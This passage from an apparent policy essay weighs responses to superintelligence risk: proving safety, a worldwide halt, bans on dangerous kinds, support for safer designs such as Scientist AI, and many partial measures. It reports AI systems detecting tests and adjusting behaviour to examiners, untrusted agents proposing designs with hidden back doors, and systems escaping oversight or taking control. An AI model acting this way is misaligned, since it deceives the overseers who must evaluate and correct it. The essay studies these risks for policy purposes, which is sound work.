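Koçak and colleagues conclude that the main divide is between "design" and "emergence". Optimists think of AI as something its makers can shape, while pessimists expect it to develop goals and abilities that nobody foresaw. In the formula, this dispute is mostly about the p's, and the dispute over whether the world could recover is about the q's. It is encouraging that these disputes are about causes, because evidence can change people's minds about causes more easily than about values. But the study relies on interviews with one podcast's guests, who are not a fair sample of experts, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them.

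### Who has to prove what

Critics of the book say that such an extreme claim needs extremely good evidence. Its defenders say that anyone who wants to build a superintelligence should have to show that it will not kill people. These demands are compatible, because the evidence could easily be too weak to show either that everyone will die or that building the system is safe.

Someone who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong can still have good reason not to build superintelligence. Suppose they see a 10% chance that the book's argument is right, which would put the risk at 95%, and a 90% chance that the critics are right and the risk is only 1%. Their overall estimate should be 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 1%, or about 10%, which is well above the critics' figure.

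*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. Barrett and colleagues point out that demonstrating aviation-level reliability takes enormously more evidence than demonstrating everyday reliability. They also want the decision-maker to show that they can explain the safety argument, challenge it, and say which parts they do not understand. AI can now write a safety case that looks convincing, so having one no longer proves that anybody understands the system.

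If the acceptable risk were 1%, the developer in the first table would have to reduce the share of the most dangerous kind to about 1%, and that share alone would account for nearly all of the acceptable risk. Current tests cannot show that the share is this low for a system able to behave differently when it has a real chance to take control.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, requiring a mathematical proof of safety before release. A theorem of Alan Turing's implies that no general procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. A particular program may still have a proof of safety, especially if its makers design it to be provable. But the proof guarantees little unless its definition of safety covers what people mean by the word and its description of the program matches the system in use. For a superintelligence, defining "does not kill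 or disempower people" might be as hard as finding the proof.

People who want to stop development must also show that stopping would be better than the alternatives. MacAskill worries that a badly run halt would give slower companies time to catch up. If development then resumed before anyone had solved alignment, there would be more competitors. In the earlier example, going from two independent developers to five raises the chance of a lethal build from 38% to 70%.

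### A worldwide halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt. This is the best policy if one lethal system would be enough to kill everyone, and either nearly every general superintelligence that people could soon build is lethal or nobody can tell which ones are. A temporary halt must also lead to a lower risk when development resumes, or it only delays the same danger. If ten years of research cut the shares of the second and third kinds in the table to 10% and 2%, and the first kind made up the rest, the risk would fall from 21.5% to about 9%.

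No government has agreed to this, but two bills would make a start, one in the United States and one in Britain. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence and a pause on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill sets penalties of up to 20 years in prison and that some employees of leading AI companies support it, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence the same month. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, and the government declined. Both campaigns also want an international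 agreement.

The prospects for a treaty depend partly on which kinds of superintelligence governments think they could control. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on one, because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that could end its own sovereignty (Browne, 2026). This is persuasive if every kind of superintelligence is uncontrollable, but a government that expects to control the one it builds will see it as a prize. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

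A regulator enforcing a halt would need to know only whether a system is general and how capable it is, not what its goals are. A protein-folding program would be easy to exempt, but the line is less clear for general systems. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say the best current models already fit this description. The ban would also cover a superhuman predictor with no goals, because the definition depends on ability.

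ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a rival definition covering systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. This definition is closer to what people fear, but a regulator might not learn that a system can escape oversight until the system has escaped.

### Rules against some kinds

Banning only the dangerous kinds would be better than a general halt if most of the risk came from a few kinds that inspectors could recognise, and if developers responded by building something safer. In the first table, a perfect ban on the third kind would reduce the risk to 12.5% if developers switched to the first kind, but only to 15% if they switched to the second. If inspectors missed a fifth of the banned systems and developers replaced the rest with the first kind, the risk would be about 14%.

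The Sanders and Casar bill includes rules of this type. Roll Call reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. These are sensible warning signs, but the ability to deceive is a poor way to separate kinds, because any system that understands people well can probably deceive them, even if it never would. The important difference is whether a system is disposed to deceive, which is much harder to test. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that systems can detect when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour to suit the examiner. Inspectors would therefore tend to miss the most deceptive systems.

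Inspectors would do better to look at how a company made a system. They could check whether its training rewarded long-range results, what data it learned from, and how long it can act without approval. Inspectors can establish these facts from company records, and a system can't change them by behaving well during a test, but they don't reveal its goals. The rules would work only as well as training methods predict danger, and researchers are still trying to establish that link.

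A milder American proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, also singles out AI agents. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal standards body publish guidelines on how organisations can use agents safely. The guidelines would be voluntary, so they would do little to stop a developer determined to build a dangerous kind of AI.

### Support for safer kinds

Governments can also pay for alternatives, as Canada and Germany are doing with Scientist AI. This is the best policy if a safer kind can be built and is either good enough that developers will adopt it or able to protect people from the other kinds. Adoption by a few developers is not enough. If one of the five independent developers switched to a kind with a 1% chance of being lethal, the chance of at least one lethal build would fall only from 70% to 62%. If all five switched, it would fall to about 5%.

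A safe kind of superintelligence could help even if it didn't replace the other kinds. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking Scientist AI whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible at all, and how to build one. An untrusted agent asked the same questions might propose a design that served its own goals, such as one with a back door hidden in the code. Bengio and colleagues think people may eventually need a safe agent for defence, because somebody hostile could turn a harmless predictor into a dangerous agent.

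This policy requires less of a regulator, because developers who want approval or money have a reason to show what they have built. A design meant for inspection should also be easier to check. The bound that Bengio and colleagues derive for their predictor is an attempt to calculate one of the p's. Part of that bound is still unmeasured, so a subsidy based on it could go to the wrong design, but that would be a less harmful mistake than approving a lethal system.

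### Many partial measures

MacAskill's approach is best if the risk is moderate, many small improvements can reduce it, and those improvements do not all fail together. Ten measures that each removed a tenth of the remaining risk would reduce 21.5% to about 7.5%. But if none of them worked on the third kind in the table, the risk would fall only to about 14%, most of it from that kind. If that kind had a 95% share, as Yudkowsky and Soares might say, the risk would stay above 90% however many such measures people took. Their opposition to relying on partial measures therefore follows from their view of the shares.

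MacAskill thinks the book's demand for a halt could do harm. He describes a potential donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but dismissed the whole subject, assuming it meant stopping AI. His critics answer that an unlikely halt is still worth demanding if nothing weaker will keep people alive. The two sides disagree about politics as much as about AI, but their policies overlap more than they seem to. MacAskill wants society to have the option of slowing down, and supporters of a halt also want governments to monitor the computing power that developers use.

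Some partial measures don't require judging which kinds of superintelligence are dangerous. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate that better security would take at least some months, and possibly six to twelve. Without better security, a company that slowed down for safety could lose its models or methods to a rival that raced ahead. Christiano admits that few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.
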